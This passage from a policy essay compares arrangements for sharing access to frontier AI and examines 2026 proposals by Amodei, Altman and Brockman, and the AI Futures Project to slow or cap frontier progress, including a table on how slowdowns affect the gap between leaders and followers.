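| A duty to serve everyone | The provider, for reasons a regulator accepts | The provider and the regulator | The same people as without the duty | The provider's machines and the regulator's independence |
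| Public compute and models | Whoever sets the budget, but only for future models | The public body, until it publishes the weights | A government that also restricts private models | Public money and imported chips |
| Delayed release of older models | The developer, until release | The developer, until release | Whoever holds the newest models | The developer's willingness to keep publishing |
| Buterin's programme | Nobody, for tools that people hold; the three bodies, for large-scale chips | Any of the three bodies, by refusing to sign | Whoever leads at the frontier, though the brake makes it harder | Chip-makers and international agreement |

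A society could combine most of these arrangements. Competing laboratories with a duty to serve, a public model as a fallback and a brake that nobody controls alone would together leave small holders less dependent on any one institution than each arrangement would by itself. A single project is hard to combine with the others because it eliminates competition between laboratories. The case for it would be strongest if a race between laboratories were about to cause a catastrophe and governments could not restrain them otherwise.

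### Would a slower frontier narrow the gap?

In autumn 2026 the heads of two leading laboratories called for limits on their own progress. In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. In his November essay he outlined a law covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit to prevent AI from taking over its own improvement entirely, and control of the overall pace. He still opposes a complete pause.

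Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling this a substantial delay because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

Whether slowing down narrows the gap depends on what the followers do. Suppose the leaders are six months ahead, the midpoint of the AI Futures Project's range.

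| Leaders' pace | Followers' pace | Lead after one year, in months of progress at today's pace |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | 6 |
| Half | Full | 0 |
| Half | Three-quarters | 3 |
| Half | Half | 6 |
| Stopped | Half | 0 |

If leaders and followers both move at half speed, the followers stay just as far behind in capability and take twice as long to reach the leaders' present position. Followers could slow this much if they depend heavily on distillation or face the same limits. Even if Anthropic had stopped all progress for six weeks, followers at full pace would have gained only those six weeks. They gain less from a delay to one stage of training, because the delayed company can keep improving its existing models.

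An international agreement might be worth having for safety, but it would probably preserve the gap between small holders and the frontier. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far more than the American lead allows, so the United States would probably need a deal with China. Such a deal would have to restrain the companies that make most of the leading open-weight models.

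### Who sets the limits?

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, company leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose evolving limits on how far AI exceeds human intelligence, instead of limits on speed. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. To measure progress, Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's average uncertainty about the next token equals that of an even choice among eight tokens.

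In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the proposal, Downes (2026) calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. A threshold that moves whenever a company shows enough safeguards is indeed a condition rather than a fixed limit, but it could still hold the leaders back while followers caught up. However, users can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model, so open-weight developers might never be able to pass a threshold that closed companies could. The rule could then keep the most capable systems closed for good, even if no one had proposed banning open models.

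The leading companies' involvement in setting limits is therefore a concern even if their motives are good. Altman and Brockman write that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power", but an agreement among competitors to cap their products' capabilities also limits competition. When Amodei called for mandatory testing in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its dominance. A rule can be justified even if it serves a company's interests. Small developers would avoid many of the costs if the rules applied only above a very high level of computing power, as Belfield recommends.

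More than one authority should then be able to tighten the rules. Amodei wants a federal law to set minimum rules that states can exceed in most areas, and he wants companies to remain liable for careless harm even if they follow the law. Mowshowitz agrees on both points.

Some of the limits proposed by the AI Futures Project could also help outsiders. One would make frontier companies use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, most of which they would have to publish. OpenAI used about half of its compute for customers in 2025. Another would let companies use AI in their own research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier, so the public could often use a model before its developer used it to build the next one. Neither rule would give small holders the weights, but both would reduce the advantage a laboratory gets from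 keeping its best systems to itself. To enforce these rules, auditors would need extensive access to the companies.
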